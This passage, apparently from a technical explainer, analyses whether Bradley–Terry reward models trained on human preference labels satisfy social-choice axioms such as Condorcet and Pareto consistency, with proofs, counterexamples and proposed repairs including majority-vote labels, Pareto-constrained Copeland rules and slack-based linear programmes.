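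But they doubt that the axiom is always desirable. Suppose a fraction p of the votes follows one set of weights and the rest follow another. The axiom requires the model to adopt the first set entirely when p is 51 per cent and the second entirely when p is 49 per cent, but a developer might prefer a compromise. The objection also applies to majority rule on complete profiles, but it is more pressing when data are sparse, because changing a pair's only label reverses the majority.

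### Checklist

1. Choose a reading of the gaps. Use completions if voters have full preferences that nobody has asked about, and observed majorities if they considered a pair and could not compare it. Observed majorities also show whether a rule agrees with the labels that exist.
2. For each pair, record the votes for each side, the reported ties and the number of voters who have not compared it. Mark every pair that is tied or uncovered.
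3. Look for a candidate that wins all its contests. If there is one, check that the rule puts it first. If there isn't, record whether every candidate has lost at least once or some candidate is still unbeaten because of ties or gaps.
4. If every pair has a majority, count each candidate's wins. There is no cycle exactly when all the counts differ, as in 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 0 for nine candidates. The rule must then rank the candidates in that order.
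5. If some pairs have no majority, use the acyclic version. If there is a cycle, check the majorities outside loops separately.
6. If the reading allows completions, add the comparisons that follow by transitivity within each ballot and apply the n/2 tests. A necessary Condorcet winner must come first. If there is no possible Condorcet winner, the axiom requires nothing. Otherwise the verdict is "undetermined", and the report should name the possible winners and the pairs that could decide between them.
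7. Report the coverage, the number of ties, the definition of a majority and the smallest number of votes behind any majority that the test relied on. If an axiom required nothing, say so instead of reporting a pass.

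## Check whether a fitted reward model meets the pairwise axioms

An auditor can test a reward model like any other rule, by sorting the responses by score and comparing the ranking with the observed majorities. For some kinds of data, theory predicts that the model will pass, so a failure points to a fault in the training. Xiao and colleagues give such a result for the two majority axioms under the one-label condition. Their proof also assumes that the model can give each response any score and that some set of scores minimises the loss. The second assumption fails on every profile where either axiom requires anything, but adding a small penalty on large scores repairs the proof.

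### Scores follow total wins

Take one prompt with m responses. Let n_ij be the number of labels that prefer response i to response j, let N_ij = n_ij + n_ji be the total number of labels on that pair, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic function. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$L(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\right).$$

At a minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero. Raising r_k slightly lowers the loss on each label that k won against j, at the rate 1 − σ(r_k − r_j), and raises the loss on each label that k lost to j, at the rate σ(r_k − r_j). Adding these up gives

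$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_k} = \sum_{j \neq k} \left[ N_{kj}\,\sigma(r_k - r_j) - n_{kj} \right] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_{j \neq k} n_{kj} = \sum_{j \neq k} N_{kj}\,\sigma(r_k - r_j).$$

This is the first-order condition. The left side is the number of labels that k won, written W_k below, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. At the minimum, the two are equal for every response.

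Now suppose every pair has the same number of labels, N. Divide both sides by N and add one half. Since σ(0) = ½, the extra half on the right can be written as a comparison of k with itself, and the sum then runs over all m responses:

$$\frac{W_k}{N} + \frac{1}{2} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma(r_k - r_j).$$

The right side is now the same increasing function of each response's score. So one response scores higher than another exactly when it has more total wins, and responses with equal wins have equal scores. This is Lemma A.1 of Xiao and colleagues, who prove it by subtracting one response's condition from another's. The last denominator in their proof contains r_k where it should contain r_j, but this doesn't affect the argument.

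The colour profile from Maura-Rivero and colleagues has five opinions on every pair. The fitted model gives red a 58 per cent chance of beating blue and an 82 per cent chance of beating green, so it predicts 5 × (0.58 + 0.82) = 7 wins for red, which is red's actual total.

When every voter has compared every pair, ranking by total wins is the Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the Borda result for human feedback in 2024. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual wins equal to predicted wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

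### The proof for one label per pair

Under the one-label condition, N is 1, so a response's total wins are the number of other responses it beats. A Condorcet winner has m − 1 wins. Every other response has lost to it and so has at most m − 2 wins, which means the Condorcet winner gets the highest score. If there is a pairwise majority ranking, the top response has m − 1 wins, the next has m − 2, and so on down to 0. Because these totals are all different, the scores reproduce the ranking. This is Theorem 3.3 of Xiao and colleagues.

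This proof uses two consequences of the one-label condition. Every pair has the same number of labels, so the scores follow total wins. Every pairwise result is also unanimous, so total wins equal contests won, and the Borda and Copeland rules agree. The colour profile has equal counts without unanimous results, so red, with 7 votes from one contest won and one lost, ranks above blue, with 6 votes from two contests won.

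### The missing minimum

Suppose a is a Condorcet winner under the one-label condition. The first-order condition for a requires m − 1 predicted probabilities to add up to m − 1. This is impossible because each is less than 1, so the loss has no minimum, and raising a's score always lowers it.

Noothigattu and colleagues' general rule uses a graph with an arrow from response i to response j whenever at least one label prefers i to j. A minimum exists exactly when, within each connected piece of the graph (ignoring the direction of the arrows), a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other. Under the one-label condition there is only one piece, so a minimum can exist only if every response has lost at least once. But then there is no Condorcet winner, and no pairwise majority ranking either, since the response at its top would be a Condorcet winner. Taken literally, Theorem 3.3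 therefore applies only to profiles on which its axioms require nothing. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the Borda theorem by assuming a finite minimiser, a condition that Xiao and colleagues do not state.

A version of the theorem's conclusion holds for scores whose loss is close enough to its lower limit. A label adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss unless the response it prefers scores higher than the other. Suppose a is the Condorcet winner, and let L* be the lowest value that the loss on all the labels not involving a can approach. Raising a's score far enough brings the total loss arbitrarily close to L*. But if some b scores at least as high as a, the label on a and b adds at least 0.69, so the total is at least L* + 0.69. Any scores with a total loss below L* + 0.69 therefore put a first. If the labels form a consistent ranking, L* is zero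 and the same reasoning applies to every pair, so scores with a total loss below 0.69 on that prompt reproduce the whole ranking.

If training starts from equal scores and changes them in small steps, it gets the order right much sooner. The first step raises or lowers each score according to the response's total wins. After that, whenever two scores become equal, the derivatives move the response with more wins ahead again.

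When the loss has no minimum, training cannot determine how large the scores should be. For three responses with the labels a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ≻ c, scores of 1, 0 and −1 give a loss of 0.75, scores of 5, 0 and −5 give 0.013, and scores of 10, 0 and −10 give 0.00009. All three sets of scores give the same ranking, but their size matters because the developer then trains the language model against the scores, not the ranking.

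### A squared penalty keeps the order

A common way to keep scores finite is to add the penalty ½λ‖r‖² to the loss, where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared scores and λ > 0 sets the penalty's strength. A minimum then exists, because the loss is never negative and the penalty grows without limit as any score grows in magnitude. The minimum is unique because the penalised loss is strictly convex.

With N labels on every pair, the first-order condition becomes

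$$W_k + \frac{N}{2} = N \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma(r_k - r_j) + \lambda r_k.$$

For every positive λ, the right side is still a single increasing function of r_k, so the scores still increase with total wins. With this penalty, the proof of Theorem 3.3 works unchanged on every profile that meets the one-label condition.

The strength of the penalty, λ, determines the gaps between scores. In the three-response example, the scores are 0.59, 0 and −0.59 when λ = 1, and about 3.39, 0 and −3.39 when λ = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the fully trained language model, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard the developer optimises. With β = 1, training multiplies the probability of a relative to b by about 1.8 under the first set of scores and about 30 under the second. Both sets come from the same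 three labels and satisfy the axioms.

### More than one label per pair

Noothigattu and colleagues studied this question in 2020, before most of the work on human feedback. One of their motivating cases was a kidney exchange, for which researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers then fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. The 2020 paper's results cover any number of comparisons per pair and models that replace the logistic function with certain other curves.

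Their first result concerns a version of Pareto optimality for pooled data. If more labels prefer a to b than b to a, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third response x, then a's score is at least as high as b's. The proof is by contradiction. If b scored higher, swapping the two scores would fit every group of labels at least as well and some better, so the original scores would not be optimal.

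The condition can fail even when every voter prefers a to b. In the colour profile all five voters prefer red to green, but red and green each have two votes against blue, so red does not have more wins against blue. With one label per pair and at least three responses, the condition is met only if a has beaten every other response and b has lost to every other one. The swapping argument still works under a weaker condition, that a has at least as many wins and at most as many losses as b against each third response. The result then covers every unanimous preference on a complete profile. It can also apply when some pairs have no labels, and it still holds with the squared penalty, since swapping two scores doesn't change the sum of their squares.

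The second result is monotonicity, which means that adding labels that prefer a to b never lowers a's score relative to any other response, and never raises b's. A developer can therefore predict which way new labels on a pair will move those two responses, but not what will happen to the rest. In one simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues, which used the related Thurstone–Mosteller model, adding comparisons between b and c reversed the order of two other candidates, a and d.

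Pairwise majority consistency fails. Their counterexample has three candidates and these results:

| Pair | Result | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3–2 | a: 0, b: 0.316 |
| a against c | 3–2 | a: 0, c: −1.256 |
| b against c | 10–1 | b: 0.316, c: −1.256 |

The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the reward model puts b first, so it also breaks Condorcet consistency. If b had beaten c only 4–1, a and b would have equal scores. Each further win over c raises b's score above a's, although none of those comparisons involves a. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the model respects a strong preference but overrides a weaker majority elsewhere, and they do not regard the example as pathological.

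The counterexample works even when every pair is compared equally often, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues write. Suppose each pair had 55 labels in the same proportions, with a beating b 33–22, a beating c 33–22 and b beating c 50–5. Then a would have 66 wins, b 72 and c 27, so b would still come first. The axiom fails because some majorities are narrow and others are lopsided, which can happen as soon as pairs have more than one label.

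Noothigattu and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They drew the winning shares for three candidates uniformly between one half and one, so that a majority ranking always existed, and the Bradley–Terry model contradicted that ranking in 16.6 per cent of cases. For equal counts, the Borda equivalence gives an exact rate of one sixth. These rates assume uniformly drawn shares, and the shares in real labels may be distributed differently.

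If every pair has the same number of labels, a response that wins all its contests by large enough majorities must come first. Suppose response a wins at least a share p of the labels in each of its contests. Its total wins, divided by the number of labels per pair, are at least (m − 1)p. A rival gets at most 1 − p from its contest with a and at most 1 from each of the other m − 2. So a must come first if p is greater than (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three responses and eight ninths for nine. With three labels per pair and nine responses, this bound guarantees first place only to a response that wins every contest 3–0.

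Unequal label counts can also produce a fitted order that isn't the one contradicting the fewest labels. If the loop from Noothigattu and colleagues has a hundred labels for a over b and one each for b over c and c over a, the fitted scores are about 2.34 for a, 0 for c and −2.34 for b. The resulting order a, c, b agrees with the hundred labels but contradicts the other two, while a, b, c would contradict only one. This breaks no axiom, because the majorities form a cycle.

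Unequal counts can also be harmless. In Halpern and colleagues' theorem, the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, so a common response appears in more pairs than a rare one. The scores then follow a weighted Borda score, which is the chance of beating a response drawn from that distribution. If every pairwise result is unanimous, this weighted score still puts a Condorcet winner first and reproduces a pairwise majority ranking. Problems arise when counts depend on the particular pair, for instance when a developer collects extra labels on comparisons that look difficult.

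Even if the models fitted to each batch separately pass an audit, the model fitted to all the batches together may fail. In another example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats c 6–4 in each of two datasets. In the first, c also beats b 100–1, and in the second, b beats a 100–1. Fitted to either dataset alone, the model ranks a above c. Fitted to both, it ranks c first and a last, because the two lopsided results together put c above b and b above a.

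### Pairs that nobody compared

If some pairs have one label and others have none, the scores no longer follow total wins, because a response can have few wins simply by having few comparisons. The Condorcet half of the theorem still holds, however. With at most one label per pair and a squared penalty, the first-order condition can be rearranged as

$$\lambda r_k = \sum_{j:\, k \text{ beat } j} \sigma(r_j - r_k) \; - \sum_{j:\, j \text{ beat } k} \sigma(r_k - r_j).$$

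Each win raises a response's score by the probability the model gave to a loss, and each loss lowers it by the probability the model gave to a win. A win over a much weaker response therefore raises the score only slightly.

Suppose a has beaten every other response, and let b be any rival. The score of a gets an upward push from every comparison, including one from its win over b:

$$\lambda r_a = \sigma(r_b - r_a) + \sum_{j \neq a,b} \sigma(r_j - r_a).$$

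The best that b can have done is to beat everyone except a, so

$$\lambda r_b \leq -\sigma(r_b - r_a) + \sum_{j \neq a,b} \sigma(r_j - r_b).$$

If b scored at least as high as a, every term in the second sum would be no larger than the matching term in the first. The right side for b would then be smaller than the right side for a, so b would score lower than a, a contradiction. The Condorcet winner therefore comes first for any penalty strength, however many of the other pairs are unlabeled.

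Other labels do not have this protection. Suppose there are seven responses and six labels: a beat b, and b beat each of the other five. Nobody has compared a with those five, or any of the five with one another. Coverage is 6 pairs out of 21, there is no Condorcet winner, and pairwise majority consistency requires nothing. But the labels contain no loop, so both the acyclic version of that axiom and the observed version of Pareto optimality require a above b. The fitted scores depend on the penalty:

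| λ | a | b | each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | −0.26 |
| 0.505 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 2.61 | 1.56 | −0.83 |
| 0.01 | 5.40 | 2.54 | −1.59 |

With λ = 1 (a penalty of ½‖r‖²), the model ranks b above a, contradicting the only label on that pair. A single win raises a's score by less than 1/λ, while five wins push b's score up and only one loss pushes it down. In effect, the penalty keeps a's score near zero because a was never compared with the other five.

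A weak penalty restores the order because it adds little to the loss even when scores are large, while contradicting a label still adds a lot. Consider scores of 10 for a, 5 for b and 0 for the rest. The six labels then add 0.04 to the loss in total. With λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.005 × (100 + 25), or about 0.63, which brings the total to 0.67. A single contradicted label would add at least 0.69. The scores that minimise the penalised loss have a total no higher than 0.67, so they cannot contradict any label. In this example the order is correct for any λ below about 0.505, but no fixed value is small enough for every dataset.

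The same reasoning covers data with loops. With a weak enough penalty, the model respects every label outside a loop, because contradicting one would add at least 0.69 to the loss without improving the best possible fit to the labels inside loops. So with at most one label per pair, the model satisfies the observed form of Heitzig's condition even when coverage is partial. If refitting the model with a smaller penalty changes any label outside a loop from contradicted to respected, the penalty rather than the labels caused the violation.

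Missing comparisons can also split the responses into groups that are never compared with each other. Noothigattu and colleagues show that adding the same number to every score in one group then leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels don't show how the groups compare. A squared penalty hides this by making the scores in each group average zero. If one group contains only good responses and another only poor ones, the best poor response can then score higher than the worst good one. An auditor should call the order between such groups undetermined, even though the model ranks every response.

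### Scores that are not free

All these results assume that each response's score can be set separately. A real reward model computes scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces for each prompt and response, so changing one score usually changes others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a simple example. Three responses have two binary features each, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the embedding keeps only the first feature. Responses (1,0) and (1,1) then have the same embedding and must get the same score, whatever the preference labels are. If (1,0) had beaten both of the others, it would be a Condorcet winner, but the model could not score it above (1,1).

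The paper splits the reward model's avoidable loss into a part from responses that the embedding merges and a part from disagreements that no set of scores can fit. For example, if each response in a loop of three beats the next with probability two thirds, a perfect fit would need each score difference to be log 2, for a total of about 2.08, but the differences around any loop must add up to zero. A richer embedding separates more responses, which reduces the first part but can expose more loops and increase the second. In experiments on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total avoidable loss was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size.

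That finding does not justify choosing a coarser embedding when the aim is to satisfy the axioms. A richer embedding that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can produce all the same scores, so its best achievable loss on the same comparisons is no higher. If its measured loss is higher, the increase must come from something else, such as incomplete training. Merging responses can hide a loop, but only by forcing ties that the labels may contradict.

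The first-order condition gives a test for these effects in a trained model. For each response, the test adds up the model's predicted probability of winning over all the labels the response appears in, then compares the sum with the number of labels it won. The two match when scores are free, there is no penalty and training is complete. A large gap shows that the penalty, early stopping or the shared parameters have moved the response's score away from the one that best fits its labels. The gap alone does not show that an axiom fails, because the responses can still be in the right order.

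### Does the theorem explain why reward models work?

Xiao and colleagues use their theorem and the practice of collecting one label per comparison to explain why reward models work well. Part of this explanation holds up. The mathematics is sound once the penalty is added, and the Condorcet half of the theorem does not need full coverage. The cost argument for collecting one label is also plausible. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce several people's answers to a single majority-vote label. This also gives the loss one unanimous result per pair, though not in the way Xiao and colleagues describe.

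The premise is less secure for the data Xiao and colleagues cite. They quote OpenAI's description of its labelling process, in which labellers received between four and nine responses to rank. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the one-label condition holds and the labels contain no cycle. But the "majority" on every pair is then that one person, and the theorem implies only that the reward model reproduces one labeller's ranking. Xiao and colleagues allow cycles because, to their knowledge, nobody required labellers to give a strict ranking, but this fits poorly with a description of people ranking responses. They also mention public datasets with only two responses per prompt, for which the theorem implies even less, only that the model prefers whichever response the labeller chose.

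In either case, the theorem covers only responses that labellers have already compared. A language model in training keeps producing new responses, and the reward model is useful only if it scores those well too. The theorem does not address whether it does, or whether a single label agrees with the majority of the population. Even a Condorcet winner with a high score may remain rare if the language model almost never produced it originally, because the formula for the trained model multiplies the score by the response's original probability.

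Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the axioms "largely incidental" because it results from cost limits, not from the method's design. A developer who can afford more labels may therefore lose it. Suppose the first labels on three responses are a over b, a over c and b over c, so the reward model ranks them a, b, c. The developer then collects more labels until the results are 3–2, 3–2 and 10–1, as in the counterexample above. The majority ranking has not changed and the evidence about it is better, but the reward model now puts b first.

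A simpler explanation of the practical success is that labellers mostly agree. In that case, the Borda rule and majority rule usually pick the same response, and the number of labels per pair makes little difference. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as primarily theoretical, and its main text reports no experiments that could separate the two explanations. A developer could test them on a dataset with several labels on every pair by fitting one reward model to all the labels and another to a single randomly chosen label from each pair, then training a language model against each. If the second language model were better despite relying on fewer labels, and its reward model ranked more of the full dataset's Condorcet winners first, that would be evidence for Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

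## Repair a rule that fails

A result can break an axiom because gaps in the data make the axiom impossible to satisfy, because the rule returned a ranking that violates it although another ranking would satisfy it, or because the reward model is too simple to express such a ranking. A repair for one of these faults often does nothing for another.

### Find the cause

Three checks separate the causes:

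1. *Can any ranking meet the requirements?* If the required pairs form a loop, no rule can meet them all. The developer must drop the requirements inside the loop, as Heitzig's condition does, or collect more comparisons.
2. *Does the violation remain when every response has its own score?* The auditor refits the data with the same loss, free scores and a weak penalty. If the violation is still there, the rule is at fault.
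3. *Can the reward model express a ranking that passes?* If free scores remove the violation, the cause is the model's restrictions or its training.

For linear reward models, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives a quick way to do the third check. The auditor looks for feature weights that score a at least 1 point above b for every pair on which the axiom requires a above b. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The 1 is arbitrary, because doubling the weights doubles every gap. If no such weights exist, the features cannot express the required ranking. If they do exist, the model could have passed, but training with the chosen loss produced different weights.

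Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear model with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided the responses are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). A model with hundreds of features can therefore usually produce any ranking of nine responses to one prompt, but this is harder when the same weights must rank the responses to thousands of prompts.

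### Replace each pair's labels by their majority

In the colour profile from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, free scores fitted to all fifteen opinions put red first, as the Borda rule does. But the ranking blue, red, green would meet all four axioms, so the failure comes from the rule.

Xiao and colleagues repair it by replacing all the labels on a pair with one label for the majority's choice. The loss becomes

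$$L_{\text{maj}}(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\!\left[w(i \succ j) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\right),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if a majority prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. The colour profile shrinks to three labels: blue over red, blue over green and red over green. Red's 5–0 win over green now counts no more than blue's 3–2 win over red. The fitted order is then blue, red, green.

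If every pair has a majority, this loss has one label per pair, so the scores rank alternatives by the number of pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues conclude in Theorem 3.4 that the modified loss satisfies all four axioms on complete profiles. Like their theorem on single labels, the theorem needs a penalty to guarantee that a minimum exists.

The Pareto part of the proof resembles the argument for the Borda rule. If every voter ranks a above b, any voter who ranks b above a third candidate z also ranks a above z. Candidate a therefore has all of b's wins, plus a win over b. Xiao and colleagues conclude only that b never ranks above a, but the extra win also rules out a tie.

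The paper's proof allows ties between voters to be broken arbitrarily, which can violate Pareto optimality even on a complete profile. Suppose one voter ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and another ranks c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. Both prefer a to b, but a and b each tie with c and d. If the tie-breaks favour b over c and d, and favour c and d over a, then b has two wins and a has one. Leaving tied pairs out of the loss avoids this if the squared penalty is in place. Entering half a label for each side also avoids it.

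### Why the Pareto guarantee needs complete ballots

The proof assumes that whoever compared b with z also ranked a. On an incomplete profile, different people may have compared each pair. Suppose sixteen voters each state one comparison, with these totals:

| Pair | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1–0 | a |
| b against c | 2–1 | b |
| b against d | 2–1 | b |
| c against a | 2–1 | c |
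| d against a | 2–1 | d |
| c against d | 2–1 | c |

Candidates b and c have two wins each, and a and d have one each. The Copeland rule therefore ranks b above a, even though a over b is the only unanimous preference in the data. The observed version of Pareto optimality requires only that a rank above b, so half of all possible rankings satisfy it.

Fitting all sixteen labels separately also puts b above a, so majority labels did not cause this failure. If thirty voters had stated a ≻ b instead of one, and nobody had disagreed, the ordinary loss would rank a above b. The majority-vote loss would still rank b above a, because it treats 30–0 and 1–0 alike. Overriding thirty unanimous labels is harder to defend than overriding a single label when every other pair has three.

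The failure requires a majority cycle, which here runs from a to b to c and back to a. If no chain of majorities led from b back to a, a would have more wins than b. An auditor who uses majority labels therefore needs to check only the unanimous pairs that lie inside majority cycles. The other three axioms still hold with incomplete data if "majority" means observed majority and first choices are strict.

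For a fixed list of responses, adding labellers does not necessarily make a majority cycle more likely. Even if every labeller ranks three responses completely at random, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 9 per cent as labellers are added, and if most of the population holds the same ranking, it falls towards zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that this probability approaches one as the number of labellers grows, which cannot be true in general for a fixed list.

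Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their repair is the number of labellers and the amount of data it requires. With one label per pair, the modified loss is identical to the ordinary one, so it does not fix the failure.

Training usually penalises a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda rule still breaks key axioms with this penalty. The penalty does improve the axiomatic properties of another rule, the von Neumann winner. This rule chooses a lottery over candidates that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single candidate. In the colour profile the lottery always picks blue. The paper recommends training methods based on the von Neumann winner, but they produce a lottery, so they replace the reward model's ranking rather than repair it.

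### When a linear model cannot follow the voters

Free scores satisfy Pareto optimality on complete profiles, but linear scores may not. Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. They also proved that these losses violate pairwise majority consistency on profiles where a linear score could satisfy it. Their counterexample has six responses, three of them near-copies of the others. As Nasipuri and colleagues note, the proof uses an incorrect set of weights, but the theorem still holds once they are corrected.

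Hollender and Kraiczy show the mechanism with one voter and three responses. With numbers filled in, the responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter weights the features 0.5 and 1, so the scores are 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.05 for c, and the voter ranks a ≻ c ≻ b. If a linear model is fitted with a weight vector that must have length 1, the best weights are about (0.998, 0.055), which give c a score of −0.09, below b.

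The voter's own weights, scaled to length 1, would have reproduced the ranking, but with a loss of 1.68 instead of 1.34. Responses b and c are so close together that their order barely affects the loss, while both comparisons with a depend heavily on the first feature, so the fit puts its limited weight on that feature. With several voters, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary, because large scores increase the loss on any pair where voters disagree.

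Majority labels do not solve this. Ge and colleagues show that a linear model fitted to them satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever the majority ranking is feasible, but that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality. The colours on a line illustrate why, although the published proof uses voters whose rankings are all feasible. With red at 0, green at 1 and blue at 2, the only available rankings are red, green, blue and its reverse. Compare two electorates:

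- the original five voters, who all prefer red to green
- three voters who rank blue ≻ red ≻ green, blue ≻ green ≻ red and red ≻ blue ≻ green, and who all prefer blue to green

The five-voter and three-voter profiles both have majorities for blue over red, blue over green and red over green. But Pareto optimality requires the ranking red, green, blue for the five voters and blue, green, red for the three. A rule that uses only the majorities must return the same ranking for both profiles, so it fails on at least one of them.

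### A Copeland rule with Pareto constraints

Ge and colleagues therefore require their own rule to respect the unanimous pairs too. *Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining candidates in order of Copeland score and takes the first that some linear score can place there without changing the positions already filled or violating a unanimous pair. The rule needs at most about m² linear programmes for m candidates.

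The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency, but it satisfies pairwise majority consistency only when the majority ranking is feasible. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, so moving the winner up on someone's ballot never makes it lose. These guarantees assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible, so there is always a feasible ranking to return.

Condorcet consistency is missing from the list, and no linear rule can guarantee it. Suppose three responses are at the corners of a triangle and a fourth is at its centre. The centre's linear score is always the average of the other three, so it can never come first. But if three voters each rank a different corner first and the centre second, the centre beats every corner 2–1.

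The model has voters submit complete rankings, but Ge and colleagues point out that the rule needs only the majority preference on each pair and the pairs on which voters are unanimous, which a developer could estimate by sampling. Sampling is more reliable for majorities than for unanimity. If 90 per cent of a population prefers a to b, there is a 73 per cent chance that three random labels will all favour a, and the rule would then treat the pair as unanimous. Enough of these false constraints can contradict one another, leaving the rule with no ranking to return.

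Another suggested repair is to fit a set of weights to each voter's labels and use them to complete that voter's ranking. This requires many labels from each voter. Thirty comparisons leave 768 weights largely undetermined, so most of the inferred ranking would come from the fitting method rather than the voter.

### A larger model or more balanced data

A more flexible reward model does not always repair the rule. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial reward models of any fixed degree can still violate Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with three voters and two features. Their construction for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a linear model and eight for a quadratic one. The voters agree on the order of only one pair of responses, which are almost identical. The other responses determine the polynomial so completely that it cannot order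 that pair correctly.

They prove the same Pareto failure for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These results rule out choosing a model size in advance that is safe for every dataset. Enlarging the model may still repair the failure on a particular dataset, since a large enough polynomial can fit any finite set of scores to distinct feature vectors. But even unlimited flexibility only recovers free scores, which still violate pairwise majority consistency when fitted to all the labels.

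In Hollender and Kraiczy's model, a voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors, but the length of that difference affects how much the pair contributes to the loss. They show that if the comparison data cover all directions equally and every difference has the same length, then linear rewards fitted with a convex, nondecreasing loss such as Bradley–Terry satisfy Pareto optimality, provided at least two voters differ. The guarantee extends to responses that nobody has compared.

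The proof relies on symmetry. With uniform data, turning the fitted weights towards a voter's own weights, without changing their length, always lowers that voter's loss. Suppose the fitted weights opposed some direction that every voter favours. Turning them towards that direction would bring them closer to every voter's weights and lower the total loss, so they could not have been optimal.

The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the one-voter example, this alone puts c back above b, but only narrowly. Uniform directions are much harder to achieve with hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not say how many comparisons would be enough. They also prove that uniform directions without equal lengths are insufficient, and that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with both.

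The theorem assumes that every voter judges every direction. This is realistic when the voters are a few written principles, but less so when they are human labellers. The loss would be the same on average if pairs were assigned to labellers at random, but not if one group labelled one kind of response and another group labelled the rest.

### Allow small departures from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues leave the features and data alone and add a correction, called slack, to each candidate's linear score. Candidate c scores ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c, where x_c is its feature vector, θ the weights and ε_c the slack. A linear programme finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the required pairs P:

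$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon} \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \geq \eta \ \text{ for every } (a,b) \in P, \qquad |\theta_j| \leq 1.$$

The margin η is the smallest permitted gap between the two scores, and the limits on θ fix the scale. In the earlier example of colours on a line, with η = 1 and the required ranking blue, red, green, the optimal solution has θ = 0.5 and a slack of −1.5 for green alone. Blue then scores 1, red 0 and green 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. These scores meet all four axioms.

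Zero slack proves that a linear score can meet the requirements on its own. This may still be possible when the slack is positive, because the margin may be too large for the allowed weights.

If the majorities contain a cycle, some must be removed. The second version of the programme sorts the candidates from fewest to most defeats and removes every majority that contradicts this order. When rankings are complete, this keeps all unanimous pairs, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a has fewer defeats and comes earlier. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it keeps all its wins. The resulting scores, including slack, satisfy all four axioms.

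Nasipuri and colleagues say their solution needs no assumptions about the voters or the method of collecting comparisons. But this proof assumes that each voter ranked all the candidates. In the sixteen-voter example, a has two defeats and b has one, so the procedure puts b first and removes the only unanimous pair. The remaining constraints include b over c and c over a, which force b above a.

A different order of removal fixes this. The developer first keeps every unanimous pair that is not in a cycle of unanimous pairs, then adds the other majorities one at a time, largest first, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the example, the procedure always keeps a above b. It also keeps every majority that is not part of a cycle, including all of a Condorcet winner's victories, so the rule still satisfies the other three axioms.

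### What happens when the slack is gone

A developer must use only the linear part to score new responses, because they have no slack. In the colour example, the linear part alone gives blue 1, green 0.5 and red 0, which reverses the one pair on which all five voters agree.

A third version of the programme therefore adds an adjustable penalty whenever the linear part misses a required margin. This discourages violations but does not eliminate them, and it applies equally to unanimous and narrow majorities. A developer who cares most about Pareto optimality could increase the penalty for the unanimous pairs.

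Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 elections, for 2,000 statements with 768 features each. The figures are the average shares of required pairs that each method reversed:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majorities |
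|---|---|---|---|
| linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| slack plus charge | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The advantage depends heavily on the number of features. With 150 features, the version with the charge reversed 23.48 per cent of all pairs, against 25.71 per cent for Bradley–Terry, but it reversed slightly more of the unanimous pairs, 9.26 per cent against 8.34. With 500 features, it was clearly better overall but still reversed 5.07 per cent of unanimous pairs, against 3.34 per cent for Bradley–Terry.

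The comparison may also make the new method look better than it is. All the percentages come from the pairs used for fitting, so they don't measure performance on unseen responses. The software fitting the Bradley–Terry model stopped after at most 100 steps, possibly before reaching the minimum. Both methods also limited each weight to between −1 and 1. This limit matters more for Bradley–Terry, whose loss falls as the gap between correctly ranked responses grows, than for the new method's programme, which needs a gap of only 0.00001.

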